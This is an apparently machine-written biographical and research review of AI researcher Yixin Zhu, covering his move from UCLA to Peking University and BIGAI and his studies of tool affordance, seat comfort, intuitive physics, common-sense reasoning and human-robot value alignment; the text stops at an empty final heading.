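# Yixin Zhu: career and research from UCLA to Peking University

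## Education, appointments and the move from Los Angeles to Beijing

Yixin Zhu (朱毅鑫) is an artificial intelligence researcher and assistant professor at Peking University. He works on giving machines common sense, the everyday knowledge that lets a person see that a stone could serve as a hammer or that a chair will be uncomfortable. He received his doctorate from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) in 2018 and was teaching in Beijing by the summer of 2021.

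Zhu first studied the physical side of common sense, in papers from 2015 and 2016 on how people use tools and how seats press on their bodies. This line of work led to a 2022 study of value alignment between people and robots, the effort to bring a machine's goals into agreement with those of the people it works for. Utility, a numerical measure of how much a person prefers one outcome to another, connects the two subjects. A program that estimates what people find comfortable from where they choose to sit is already learning something about their preferences.

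Zhu trained in a laboratory that received US military research funding. He now works alongside a Chinese state-backed institute that his former adviser directs.

### The UCLA years

Yixin Zhu, a computer vision researcher, has a doctorate in statistics, according to Peking University's School of Psychological and Cognitive Sciences. His adviser, Song-Chun Zhu, held posts in both statistics and computer science, and statistical modelling was central to the adviser's work on vision. Peking University's *Song-Chun Zhu* lists a Harvard doctorate in 1996, short spells at Brown, Stanford and Ohio State, and a move in 2002 to UCLA, where he became a full professor in 2006. In 2003 he shared the Marr Prize, then the highest honour in computer vision.

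Song-Chun Zhu, Yixin Zhu's adviser, directed the Center for Vision, Cognition, Learning and Autonomy (VCLA) at UCLA until 2020. The laboratory's research ranged from image analysis to language, cognition and robots. Yixin Zhu's dissertation, *Visual Commonsense Reasoning*, is similarly broad. It draws on computer vision, robotics and cognitive science, and treats functionality, physics, causality and utility as four dimensions of what a machine should understand in a scene. Song-Chun Zhu co-wrote 20 of the 21 papers from 2015 to 2018 on the psychology school's list of Yixin Zhu's publications.

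Zhu's background before the doctorate is less clear. The biographies on his homepage and on the two faculty pages at Peking University all start with UCLA and give no earlier degree. His *Publications* includes a 2011 report on the security of Android phones, then nothing until the first vision papers of 2015, so he had done some work on computer security before turning to vision. The report does not show where he was studying in 2011 or for what degree.

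After the doctorate, Zhu stayed at VCLA as a postdoctoral researcher on projects funded by the US Navy and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. The Navy money probably came through MURI, a US Defense Department programme for interdisciplinary university research. Song-Chun Zhu was principal investigator of a MURI project from 2016 to 2021 called Visual Commonsense Reasoning, which is also the title of Yixin Zhu's dissertation.

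DARPA's funding is easier to connect to a result. *Artificial intelligence expert Zhu Songchun return to China from US* (2020), a South China Morning Post story reprinted by Peking University, describes a DARPA-funded project on robots that earn people's trust by explaining their own behaviour. The description matches a 2019 *Science Robotics* article that Yixin Zhu wrote with nine co-authors.

The latest dated evidence of Zhu at UCLA is a long position paper, *Dark, Beyond Deep* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2020), which lists him as first author with VCLA as his affiliation. The paper criticised deep learning for using big data on small tasks.

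### Song-Chun Zhu's return and three Beijing institutions

In late September 2020, Peking University announced that Song-Chun Zhu had joined to lead its Institute for Artificial Intelligence. He told the university that he had old friends and colleagues at both Peking and Tsinghua universities, and that he chose Peking for its strength in the humanities and social sciences.

Few people in his position moved to China. Carnegie Endowment (2025) followed up 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at US institutions in 2019. Eighty-seven were still at US institutions, ten had left for Chinese companies or universities, and three had gone to other countries.

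Peking University set up the Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2019 to coordinate AI work across the campus, where more than a hundred staff in engineering, mathematics, psychology, medicine, philosophy and law had some part in the field. The institute was already a year old when Song-Chun Zhu took it over and gave it a new direction, although Peking University's *A New Practice for Undergraduate Program in General AI* (2021) credits him with establishing it.

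The second institution was the new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), with Song-Chun Zhu as director. The September 2020 announcement had mentioned it as a separate institute that Peking University was planning with the city, the central government and other universities. Its aim is artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that matches or exceeds human ability at most mental tasks. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* names the Beijing municipal government and China's science ministry as its backers.

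The fullest outside account of BIGAI comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which studies technology for US policymakers. CSET found that BIGAI had chosen to work on what it calls "small data, big task" research, in which a system should learn many things from few examples, as a child does, rather than pursue the very large language models of OpenAI and Google. Yixin Zhu had helped to make the case for this approach in *Dark, Beyond Deep*, written in the year BIGAI opened, and the slogan reverses that paper's complaint. CSET also counted about 30 leading scientists whom BIGAI had recruited after they were educated at American or British universities, several of them trained under US government programmes. Song-Chun Zhu had told state bodies that the project mattered as much as "two bombs, one satellite", China's Cold War programme to build nuclear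 weapons and reach orbit.

Song-Chun Zhu thought recruiting abroad could not supply enough people, so he started the third institution, the Tong class, an undergraduate programme in general AI at Peking and Tsinghua universities. Its name comes from the Chinese character *tong* (通), which begins the Chinese words for general education and general use. According to *最强联合PLUS！北大清华通用人工智能实验班开启！*, a Peking University feature from spring 2021, Song-Chun Zhu started work in October 2020 and immediately gathered colleagues to design a curriculum. He gave a first lecture to prospective students in November, and the recruiting meeting followed in December. By late January 2021 the Peking class had its first 26 students. Tsinghua opened admissions in April, with 30 places.

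Peking's version is in Yuanpei College, which lets undergraduates choose freely among subjects, and Tsinghua's is in the department of automation. Students at Peking take core mathematics, physics and computing. The plan added seven core AI courses, four courses that combine AI with the humanities and social sciences, and three practical courses. The curriculum covers six fields that Song-Chun Zhu believes separated after the 1980s and should be reunited: vision, language, cognition, robotics, machine learning and multi-agent systems.

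Song-Chun Zhu's return linked the three institutions. He headed both the Institute, which ran the teaching for Peking's Tong class, and BIGAI, where Tong students from both universities could do research side by side. BIGAI's *About Us* describes it as a non-profit organisation affiliated with the two universities, while CSET's *Summary of Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence* treats it as operationally merged with their AI centres. That may overstate the legal position, but it fits the daily arrangements, and the ties have since grown closer. In 2023 BIGAI and Peking University founded a joint state key laboratory for general AI, also directed by Song-Chun Zhu, according to the BIGAI booklet *迈向通用人工智能* (World Robot Conference, 2026).

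### Zhu's posts at Peking University

Yixin Zhu joined Peking University some time between the 2020 position paper and the summer of 2021. The later date comes from the course page for *Directed Research in AI System (I)* (Zhu, 2022), which lists a summer 2021 run as the first of two earlier ones. Song-Chun Zhu, the former adviser, had taken up his own post in October 2020. Judging by the dates, Yixin Zhu seems to have followed him within a year, but the biographies don't explain how Yixin Zhu came to be hired.

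Zhu is an assistant professor at Peking University, but the university's websites differ on his department. Peking University's *Yixin Zhu* places him in the Institute for Artificial Intelligence, while the School of Psychological and Cognitive Sciences lists him as one of its assistant professors, with the right to supervise doctoral students. He most likely holds a joint appointment, since the Institute was set up to bring together people from different schools and the psychology school's entry also mentions a role there. This would fit his research, which he publishes at cognitive science conferences as well as vision and robotics ones.

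The psychology school is the source for most of his other titles:

- Boya young scholar, a Peking University title for junior faculty.
- Assistant to the dean of the Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The dean is Song-Chun Zhu, so this post has Zhu working directly for his former adviser.
- Executive director of a research centre for computational cognition and common-sense reasoning.
- Class head of the Tong class that entered Yuanpei College in 2021.

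It also credits him with a place in Beijing's "Nova" scheme for young scientists.

Peking University's *Artificial General Intelligence Centers* also lists the centre, under the name Center for Computational Cognitive Science and Commonsense Reasoning, with Yizhou Wang as director and Zhu as executive director. The centre studies how the brain perceives, learns and remembers, how people form and apply common-sense knowledge, and how to model all of this on a computer. Wang was also the professor in charge of research projects for the first Tong class. Zhu also directs his research group at the university, the Cognitive Reasoning Lab (CoRe Lab).

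### Zhu and BIGAI

None of Zhu's three biographies lists a post at BIGAI, though his adviser, research programme and colleagues might lead a reader to expect one. The homepage and the Institute's entry both name the CoRe Lab as the group he directs. The psychology school gives a much longer list of titles, down to head of an undergraduate class, but none of them is at BIGAI. If Zhu had a substantial formal role there, it would be strange for all three biographies to omit it.

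Zhu worked with BIGAI on his 2022 summer course, which enrolled 100 students from Peking and Tsinghua. He credited two BIGAI staff members, Yuxi Ma and Fang Peng, with making it possible by coordinating between the universities. Two weeks of the course were listed in the timetable as BIGAI lectures, with ten speakers.

The psychology school lists 23 of Yixin Zhu's papers for 2024 and 2025, and at least one of those ten speakers is an author on 18 of them. Siyuan Huang, who works on three-dimensional scenes and human movement, and Chi Zhang, who works on reasoning, appear most often. Song-Chun Zhu is an author on only five of the 23, a much smaller share than in the UCLA years. Judging by these papers, Yixin Zhu now collaborates at BIGAI less with its director than with researchers of his own generation, several of whom had already written papers with him at UCLA.

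BIGAI's list of research results (*科研成果*) includes two papers from 2024 that Zhu co-wrote, one on learning concepts from a few examples and one comparing the social intelligence of people and machines. The listing does not show who pays Zhu's salary, because every institution that employs one of a joint paper's authors can count the paper as its own.

Overlapping teams make it harder to separate Peking University's work from BIGAI's. *Cognitive Reasoning* (2022), an outline of a Peking University research theme, puts Zhu in the same group as Chi Zhang and Lifeng Fan, who had both given BIGAI lectures that summer. The lab names are also similar. BIGAI has a Cognitive and Reasoning Lab, where Yi-Long Lu, who holds a doctorate from Peking University's psychology school, is a research scientist. Zhu's Cognitive Reasoning Lab is a different group, based at the university, but the 2022 timetable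 labelled three of the BIGAI lectures "CoRe". A mention of "CoRe" beside Zhu's name is therefore weak evidence of a BIGAI post. According to the documents, he is a Peking University professor who shares papers, students and a research programme with BIGAI.

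## Tools, forces and everyday physics

Zhu's doctoral research was about how a machine can recognize what an object is for, not only what it is called. Most recognition programs of the time relied on appearance. One trained on pictures of hammers could label a new hammer, but it could not recognize that a stone would also crack a nut, because the stone looks nothing like a hammer.

The concepts of affordance and functionality help describe what the program is missing. Affordance, a term from the psychologist James J. Gibson, is what an object or place lets a person do with it, such as sitting, grasping or pouring. Functionality is what the object can do to something else during a task. A fist-sized stone affords grasping because it fits the hand, and it can function as a nutcracker because it is hard and heavy enough to break a shell. A boulder could also break the shell but is too heavy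 to lift, and a tennis ball fits the hand but would not crack the nut.

### Choosing a tool

In *Understanding Tools* (2015), Zhu, Zhao and Song-Chun Zhu built both ideas into a program that picks an object for a job. The program divides a tool into an affordance basis, the part the hand holds, and a functional basis, the part that touches the target. The functional basis can be a single spot (as on a hammer), an edge (an axe) or a flat area (a shovel). The program then adds a movement, taken from recordings of people doing tasks such as hammering and shovelling, and calculates the physical effects. A depth camera, which records distance as well as colour, supplies only the object's shape, so the program has to work out the grip, the swing and the force.

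It does this with thirteen physical quantities, most of which it derives from simpler ones. The scanned shape gives volume, an estimate of the material gives density, and their product is mass. The path of the swing gives velocity and acceleration. Mass times acceleration gives force, and force divided by contact area gives pressure.

The program learns each task from one video, in which a person picks a tool from several candidates and uses it. The researchers assume that the person chose well, so if the person passed over a heavier tool, weight was probably not what mattered. The program applies this reasoning to every quantity by generating many random alternatives with other tools, grips and swings, and finding the quantity on which the person's choice beats most of them. In the nut-cracking task, which had ten candidate tools, that quantity was force.

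Each possible use of a tool has a list of physical quantities, φ, and a score, R = ω · φ, where ω holds one weight per quantity. The program learns weights that rank the demonstrated use above as many alternatives as possible. The formula can combine quantities, but in the experiments the researchers had the program select a single quantity for each of the two bases.

Given unfamiliar objects, the program tries many grips, contact points and movements on each, calculates the quantity it learned from the video, and picks the object with the highest value. After one video of a hammer cracking a nut, it chose a wooden leg from the household objects on a desk to do the same job.

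The researchers tested the program on 452 scanned objects: ordinary tools, household objects and stones. They first asked forty people which physical quantities mattered in four tasks. People mostly named force and momentum for cracking nuts and pressure for chopping wood, and the program gave similar answers. People agreed less about shovelling dirt and painting a wall.

Four people then ranked candidate objects for three of the tasks. The table shows how closely the program's rankings correlated with theirs, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The first column of figures shows the correlation when the program scored each object by the average result of random uses, the second when it found the best use itself, and the third when people supplied the best use.

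| Task | Objects | Random use | Program's use | People's use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chop wood | Tools | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Chop wood | Household objects | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Chop wood | Stones | 0.20 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Shovel dirt | Tools | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Shovel dirt | Household objects | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Shovel dirt | Stones | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Paint wall | Tools | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
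| Paint wall | Household objects | 0.11 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Paint wall | Stones | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The program did better than random use in seven of the nine cases, with an average correlation of 0.47 compared with 0.21. Its best results are impressive for a system that had seen one demonstration. The results are very uneven, though Zhu and colleagues describe the agreement as consistent across the three kinds of object. Painting seems to depend on something the thirteen quantities leave out, perhaps how well a surface holds paint. In chopping with ordinary tools, the correlation rose from 0.48 to 0.83 when people chose how to use the tool, so the program had learned a suitable quantity but often used the tool in the wrong way.

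The program was better at finding where to hold a tool than where to strike with it. Its top choice of grip was always within about 3.3 cm of the place people marked, but its top choice of contact point was up to 7 cm away, a large error on a hand tool. The study did not compare the program with any rival system, so it cannot show how much the physics adds over a good appearance-based method. It covers only rigid objects that fit in one hand, which excludes tools such as scissors.

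### Learning comfort from where people sit

A year later Zhu applied the same method to chairs. Earlier programs had recognised seats by checking whether a sitting figure would fit the shape of the furniture, so a concrete ledge and an armchair could score equally well. In *Inferring Forces and Learning Human Utilities From Videos* (2016), Zhu, Jiang and colleagues calculated how hard each seat would press on the body.

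They began with recordings of people sitting, which they grouped into seven typical poses. They turned each pose into a soft, elastic body with more than 2,000 points on its mesh and divided it into 14 parts, such as hips, back and lower arms. In the simulation, this body is placed in a scanned room and gravity pulls it down until it comes to rest. They added up the contact forces at the points on each body part to get its load, then divided by the number of points in contact to get a measure of local pressure.

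Videos of people choosing seats then show which loads people accept. In these videos, the hips almost always carried a load, the upper legs and lower arms often carried a fairly large one, and the feet often touched something but with little force. The range of loads that people accept on a body part is its comfort interval, and a load outside it counts as discomfort.

Besides pressure, the program records how the person is placed relative to other objects, such as a monitor, and how far they have to walk to the seat. It treats the seat a person chose as the right answer and compares it with more than 4,000 simulated sittings in the same room, after removing any that are too similar to the real one. As in the tool study, it looks for weights that rank the real choice first.

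A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose recorded sittings put 300 to 450 newtons on the hips and 20 to 60 on each lower arm. A person walks into an office and chooses an armchair facing the desk over a softer sofa by the door, which faces the wall. On a scale from 0 to 1, the armchair scores 0.9 for comfort, 0.9 for direction and 0.5 for closeness, while the sofa scores 1.0, 0.1 and 0.9. Comfort alone would put the sofa first, so the program has to give the other features some weight to match the person's choice. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the armchair gets 0.82 and the sofa 0.71.

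The program can use the same weights to rank a chair it has never seen. Suppose a hard chair without arms puts 480 newtons on the hips and nothing on the lower arms, both outside the comfort intervals. It scores 0.4 for comfort, 0.9 for direction and 0.8 for closeness, for a total of 0.63, which ranks it below both of the other seats.

In tests, when the program ranked poses by pressure alone, some of the top ones had the body lying on a desk or upside down, because these positions spread the load well. Adding the position of nearby objects removed such poses, and adding the walk from the door gave the most natural results. Four people also ranked the program's highest-scoring poses, but the researchers plotted the agreement without giving a number, so the results are hard to compare with those of the tool study.

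### Does a choice of seat reveal a preference?

Zhu and colleagues describe what they learn as human utility, which they define as the pleasure and satisfaction that drive what people do. A choice of seat is only limited evidence of this, because people also sit next to friends, leave the best chair for a guest, return to yesterday's seat or take the only one free. The study allows for some of these reasons by including direction and walking distance, but the program can attribute a choice only to features on its list. If someone picks a hard chair because a friend is sitting beside it, the program will attribute the choice to pressure, direction or distance.

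Something like this happened in the study. The person in one training video sat in an armchair with both arms supported, and the program gave low scores to poses at a nearby chair without arms. The person may have wanted armrests, or may have wanted that place at the desk and just happened to get a chair with armrests.

The assumption that people choose well is safer for tools than for seats. A person cracking a nut has one obvious goal, and success is easy to see, whereas a person choosing a seat has several goals and may care little about any of them. The 2016 study did not have the same people choose among different chairs in the same position, or rate each chair after sitting in it, so it cannot separate comfort from the other goals. It shows that pressure helps a program predict plausible sitting positions, but not that the learned weights measure comfort.

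### Pouring syrup and sand

Both programs use physics simulation as an engineering tool. Zhu also worked with UCLA psychologists James Kubricht and Hongjing Lu to study whether people run similar simulations in their heads. Psychologists use the term "intuitive physics" for the everyday ability to predict how objects and liquids will behave without calculation.

Kubricht, Zhu and colleagues took an older puzzle as their starting point in *Probabilistic simulation predicts human judgments about substance dynamics*. Two glasses, one wide and one thin, hold water to the same height, and people are asked which must tilt further before the water pours out. The researchers recount that only 34 per cent of people in the original study correctly named the thin glass, but 95 per cent tilted it further when they closed their eyes and imagined pouring, which suggests that people know more physics than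 they can state.

In *Probabilistic Simulation Predicts Human Performance on Viscous Fluid-Pouring Problem* (2016), Kubricht, Jiang and colleagues added a second liquid. They showed 152 UCLA students videos of a runny liquid like water and a thick one like syrup. The students then saw two containers, one for each liquid, and said which would have to tilt further before it began to pour. Each container was 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent full, which made 16 combinations.

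The researchers compared people's answers with those of a noisy simulation. A perfect simulation always gives the same answer, but people disagree with one another. The model therefore starts each run with slightly wrong values for the volume and thickness of the liquids, simulates the pour and records which container spills last. It predicts that the share of people who choose the syrup will match the share of runs in which the syrup spills last.

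This model's predictions correlated with people's answers at 0.995. A cruder simulation, which replaced the liquid with rigid balls, reached 0.966. Two statistical models with no physics in them reached 0.949 and 0.925. The simulations did best, but the paper's statement that the statistical models "fail to fit human performance" is too strong. The cruder simulation did well with only about 30 balls, according to the longer manuscript, compared with at least 10,000 particles in the full simulation, so people could be using a very rough mental picture of a liquid.

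The researchers also argue that people were not using a simple rule, such as "the emptier container pours last". For three combinations in which the water container was slightly emptier, they tested whether the share of people choosing syrup was above zero. The test statistics imply that it was between 30 and 40 per cent. This rules out everyone following that rule, but the same split could arise if some people went by volume and others by thickness. Stronger evidence comes from a follow-up with realistic water and honey, in which people consistently said the honey would pour last even when there was less water.

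In *Consistent Probabilistic Simulation Underlying Human Judgment in Substance Dynamics*, Kubricht, Zhu and colleagues (2017) extended the idea to sand, which people handle less often. In the first experiment, 108 students predicted the shape of the pile sand would form after falling from a funnel at four heights. In the second, 90 students, 30 for each substance, predicted how liquid, sand or a set of balls would divide between two basins after falling past round obstacles. The table gives the typical gap between each model and people's answers, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match.

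| Task | Noisy simulation | Regression | Exact physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sand pile, still image | 0.101 | 0.171 | 0.458 |
| Sand pile, video | 0.104 | 0.148 | 0.445 |
| Basins, liquid | 0.081 | 0.077 | 0.145 |
| Basins, sand | 0.080 | 0.120 | 0.170 |
| Basins, balls | 0.102 | 0.191 | 0.186 |

In every row, the noisy simulation comes closer to people's answers than exact physics does. It also comes closer than regression, a standard statistical method, in every row except liquid. There, regression is slightly closer and scores better on a measure that penalises complicated models, although Kubricht and colleagues write that the simulation was consistently better on that measure. The simulation's answers for liquid still correlated more strongly with people's, at 0.93 against 0.77 for regression.

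The competing methods were at a disadvantage in the sand-pile task, where they had only three funnel heights to learn from before predicting the fourth. A third competing method, a machine-learning method called XGBoost, has typical gaps of 1.4 to 2.1 in the basin task. Two proportions can't differ by more than 1, so either the model gave impossible answers or the figures contain an error. The 2017 results support noisy simulation as a good single account of liquid, sand and balls, but they are weaker evidence that no simpler method would work.

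### The dissertation

*Visual Commonsense Reasoning* brings these studies together in three parts. The first is about understanding objects and rooms and opens with the tool and seat studies. The second is about robots and includes work on how they can learn tasks such as opening a medicine bottle from both the movements a person makes and the forces they apply. The third covers human cognition and includes the pouring and sand experiments.

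Most of this work uses simulation. Zhu's programs judge a tool or a chair by calculating physical effects that a camera cannot capture. The pouring experiments suggest that people may do something similar, which is a reason to build machines this way. The simulators came from computer graphics, and Chenfanfu Jiang, a UCLA researcher in that field, was an equal first contributor to the seat study and the liquid and sand papers.

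The dissertation also applies affordance to things people don't touch. In one chapter, a simulation of heat and air flow estimates the temperature anywhere in a room, so that a program can judge where a heater or cooler would suit the people using the room. *Visual Commonsense Reasoning* calls this "intangible affordance", because the benefit reaches people through the air. Other chapters deal with containers, including how to track an object placed inside another, and with generating artificial rooms to train vision programs.

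The parts share a method more than a working system. The tool program uses its own list of physical quantities, the seat program models a soft body, and the liquid experiments use a particle simulator. The dissertation describes its four dimensions of scene understanding as "largely orthogonal", meaning that each can vary without the others. These dimensions later became four of the five kinds of common sense in the FPICU programme.

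### When people stop simulating

In later work in Beijing, Zhu questioned how much simulation people and machines need. In a 2022 paper, Zhu, Shiqian Li and others examined whether a machine has to predict how objects will move in order to reason about them at all. Three years later, the group studied a similar question in people.

In *A simulation-heuristics dual-process model for intuitive physics*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) studied pouring again, this time with marbles. They recruited 43 students and excluded one whose answers hardly varied. Each student saw 54 cups and used a slider to estimate how far each cup had to tilt before a marble fell out. The cups differed in shape, in how full they were, and in the size and shape of the marbles.

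People overestimated the tilt by about 8 degrees on average when a small tilt was enough, and underestimated it by about 10 when the cup needed a large one. The switch from overestimating to underestimating came at around 65 degrees. Below that point, a noisy simulation matched people's answers well, with a correlation of 0.89, but no setting of the simulation could reproduce the underestimates above it. For those larger tilts, a simple rule that adds up fixed amounts for the cup's shape, how full it is, and the marbles' size and shape worked better, with a correlation of 0.84.

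The researchers explain this as a change of strategy, in which people simulate small tilts and use a shortcut for larger ones, which take longer to imagine. Their combined model switches from simulation to the shortcut at 68.2 degrees. Across all 54 cups, its predictions had a correlation of 0.83 with people's answers and a typical error of 10.0 degrees. Simulation alone had a correlation of 0.77 and a typical error of 17.5 degrees, and the shortcut alone had a correlation of 0.73 and a typical error of 12.1 degrees.

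The combined model fits best, but the study does not rule out a simpler explanation. The slider ran from 0 to 135 degrees, so its midpoint was 67.5, almost exactly the angle at which the model switches strategies. People who are unsure often drift towards the middle of a scale, which alone would make them overestimate small angles and underestimate large ones. A slider with a different range would help to decide between the two explanations, because a real change of strategy should stay at the same angle. Li and colleagues also fitted the model to all the data at once, so the results do not show how well it would predict new answers. They had no measure of how long people spent simulating, so they used the tilt angle instead.

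*Neural Force Field*, a 2026 paper by Li, Zhu and three others, is about how a neural network can learn physical reasoning from a few examples and apply it to new situations. Zhu lists it for ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The earlier tool study had the same aim, and its system learned a task from one video, but the researchers had supplied the physical laws in advance. A companion paper at the same conference is about predicting motion directly from raw visual data, whereas the 2016 seat study needed people to label the objects in each scanned room by hand.

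The newer work addresses two early limits, the reliance on hand-written physics and on carefully prepared scenes. The marble study addresses a third by allowing for shortcuts as well as simulation. A 2022 robotics paper extends the work on tool use from choosing an object to planning how a robot can use a tool with the least effort in its joints. The difficulty with the seat study remains, because a better prediction of how a cushion presses on someone's back does not show whether that person chose the chair for its cushion or because a friend was sitting next to it.

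## Common sense, value alignment and machine personality

*Dark, Beyond Deep*, a 2020 position paper in the journal *Engineering*, turned Zhu's work on tools, chairs and liquids into a general argument about what computer vision was missing. Zhu and eleven colleagues from UCLA and MIT argued that vision research had limited itself to asking what is in a picture and where it is. In one of their examples, a photograph of a household scene, a person can tell that water is about to come out of the kettle and that somebody stood the ketchup bottle upside down to make it easier to pour. A person can also tell that the dog must be on a glass table, because otherwise it would be hanging in the air.

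Seeing these things takes five kinds of common sense, abbreviated FPICU: functionality, physics, intent, causality and utility. Zhu's dissertation had covered four of them, and the paper adds intent, or what other people are trying to do. Causality is the foundation in this scheme. Physics applies it to objects, functionality concerns what people can do with those objects, and intent and utility explain why they do it.

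The word "dark" comes from cosmology. Visible matter makes up less than 5 per cent of the universe, and physicists infer the rest from its effects. Zhu and colleagues treat darkness as a matter of degree. A program can recognise a face from its appearance, but chairs are harder because their shapes vary so much, and water inside a closed kettle is invisible to a camera.

The usual practice was to train a program on masses of labelled pictures to do one narrow job. Zhu and his co-authors called this "big data for small tasks" and proposed replacing it with "small data for big tasks".

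### What very large models changed

These two slogans leave out big data for big tasks, the combination that came to dominate the field. General models trained on enormous collections of text and images now answer questions about physics, tools and motives, though nobody built the five domains into them. This is the main objection to the paper, and some of Zhu's later work supports it. *Code over Words*, a 2026 paper on Zhu's publication list, is about language models that struggle to set aside learned associations such as "lava is dangerous" when the context calls for it. A model with that problem has already absorbed some common sense.

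Causal transfer is a harder test. In 2020, Zhu and colleagues described a puzzle in which people work out how the levers in a room unlock a door, then apply what they learned in a room that looks different. People improved with experience, while programs trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) did worse in the new room.

In *Grounding Before Generalizing* (2026), Xiang, Ma and colleagues, including Yixin Zhu and Song-Chun Zhu, gave the puzzle to four general models. Each room has seven levers, some of which do nothing, and three combinations that open the door. In some rooms one first lever unlocks several second levers, and in others several first levers unlock the same second one. The solver has 30 attempts to find all three combinations. In the transfer test, the models first read the solutions to an earlier room with the same structure but a different layout.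 The figures for people come from a 2018 experiment.

| Solver | Average attempts from scratch | Average attempts after an earlier room | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20.7 | 13.9 | −33% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.8 | 17.4 | +11% |
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 15.7 | 12.9 | −18% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 9.1 | 7.3 | −19% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.4 | 17.3 | −10% |

Only the improvements for people and Gemini were statistically reliable. People with experience found their first combination after about 5 attempts instead of 9, while no model found its first one reliably sooner. Gemini improved afterwards, finding its second combination in 1.1 attempts instead of 3.3. Xiang and colleagues conclude that people can apply an abstract idea from the start in a new room, whereas models benefit from experience only after finding one solution there.

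That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison has problems. Gemini needed 4.75 attempts to find its first combination from scratch, slightly fewer than people needed with experience, so it had less room to improve. People had also explored earlier rooms themselves, while the models only read a list of solutions, so some of the human gain may come from practice with the task.

Some models did worse when they had to work from images alone. GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 100 to 39 per cent in one type of room and from 67 to 10 per cent in the other, but Gemini solved every room in every format.

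Xiang and colleagues go further and write that the gap "is not a matter of scale or data", but they did not vary either one, and newer models have since replaced all four that they tested. The objection to *Dark, Beyond Deep* is mostly right, because very large data produced much of the breadth that the paper expected to come from small data. The 2026 study still supports a narrower claim, that people got more from previous experience than these models did.

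### Explanations and trust

Zhu moved from common sense to value alignment through utility, the last of the five domains. The seating study had inferred people's preferences by watching them choose. A robot teammate can also propose a plan, explain it and ask for a reaction. Zhu's group first studied how robots explain their plans.

Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *A tale of two explanations*, taught a robot to open medicine bottles, some with safety caps. Zhu was one of three corresponding authors. The robot learned from 64 demonstrations by people wearing a glove with force sensors. One part of its software learned the usual order of steps, such as grasp, push, twist and pull. Another part predicted the next step from the forces on the gripper, and the robot did best when it used both.

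The researchers then showed 150 people videos of the robot succeeding once and failing once. One group saw only the videos. The other groups also saw a live display of the planned steps, a live display of the forces, both displays, or a written summary at the end. Everyone rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they believed the robot could open a bottle.

People who saw the planned steps, with or without the forces, gave higher trust ratings than people who saw no explanation or only the summary. The force display alone made no reliable difference, even though touch mattered most for the hardest cap. So the information that raises people's trust can differ from the information that makes the robot work. The written summary helped people predict the robot's next move but did not raise their trust.

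The effect may not last. *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot* (Rosenthal and Carter, 2020) found that explanations affected trust at first, but the difference faded over repeated trials. The people in the bottle study saw only two runs before giving their ratings.

### The scouting game

Three years later the group combined explanation and preference learning. For *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (2022), Yuan, Gao and colleagues built a computer game in which a human commander works with three robot scouts. The scouts must cross an unknown 20-by-20-square map. On the way they can save time, investigate suspected bombs, explore more of the map or collect gold.

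The game gives the commander a percentage for each of these four goals, and the percentages add up to 100. The scouts know the goals but not the percentages, and they start by assuming 25 per cent for each. The commander cannot steer the scouts or tell them the percentages.

In each round, every scout proposes a route and the commander accepts or rejects it. The scouts then revise their estimate of the percentages and move on. They propose the routes they currently think best because these also let the commander see what they believe, even though more unusual routes might teach the scouts more.

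The learning rule resembles the one in the tool and seat studies, with a weight for each goal. The scouts assume that a commander is more likely to accept a route that serves the important goals:

P(accept) = exp(β θ·f₁) / [exp(β θ·f₁) + exp(β θ·f₀)]

Here θ is the list of four weights, f₁ is what the team would achieve on each goal with the proposed route, and f₀ is what it would achieve without that route. The number β sets how reliably the commander picks the better option. After each answer, the scouts shift the weights to make that answer more likely.

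Suppose, with invented numbers, that a scout proposes a detour for gold. With the detour, the plan scores 0.2 for time, 0.4 for bombs, 0.5 for exploration and 0.9 for gold. Without it, the scores are 0.9, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. If the scouts weight each goal at 25 per cent, the totals are 0.50 and 0.45, so with β at 1 they estimate the chance of acceptance at about 51 per cent. The commander rejects the proposal. With a step size of 0.2, the scouts revise their estimate of the commander's weights to about 33 per cent for time, 26 for bombs, 23 for exploration and 18 for gold.

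The scouts also assume that the commander is trying to teach them. Three yes-or-no answers make eight possible replies, and a helpful commander will choose the one that moves the scouts closest to the true weights. The scouts can therefore learn from the replies the commander did not choose. Yuan and colleagues compare this to hearing someone ask for warm coffee and concluding that they don't want it hot.

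### What the explanations changed

The participants were psychology students at two University of California campuses, and the final analysis covered 135 of them in three equal groups. One group saw only the proposed routes. Another also got a brief reason, for example that a route was among the best for saving time. The third got a fuller explanation, including what the route would sacrifice and how the scouts' estimate of the weights was changing. The scouts learned in the same way in all three groups.

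The researchers measured agreement by comparing how the scouts and the commander ranked the goals. A score of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The scouts scored about 0.2 with no explanation, 0.4 with brief explanations and 0.5 with full ones, although the last two did not differ reliably. Since the learning rule was the same, the improvement must have come from the people, who gave more useful answers when they knew the reasons.

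Explanations also helped people understand the scouts. During the game, participants guessed what weights the scouts were using. Those given full explanations guessed best, and those given none did not improve.

These scores are modest. If no goals are tied, a score of 0.5 means three quarters of the pairs of goals are in the right order and 0.2 means 60 per cent are, compared with half for guessing. The scouts' scores levelled off a quarter of the way through the game, so later rounds did little to correct the remaining errors. The researchers also excluded 13 people, seven of them from the full-explanation group, because their alignment scores were unusually high or low. Excluding people based on the result under study can distort the comparison.

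Trust did not differ between the groups, unlike in the bottle study. One likely reason is that the scouts always reached their destination, so people had little cause for doubt. This fits simulations in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, 2024), where alignment mattered for trust when the task was risky.

### What "bidirectional" means

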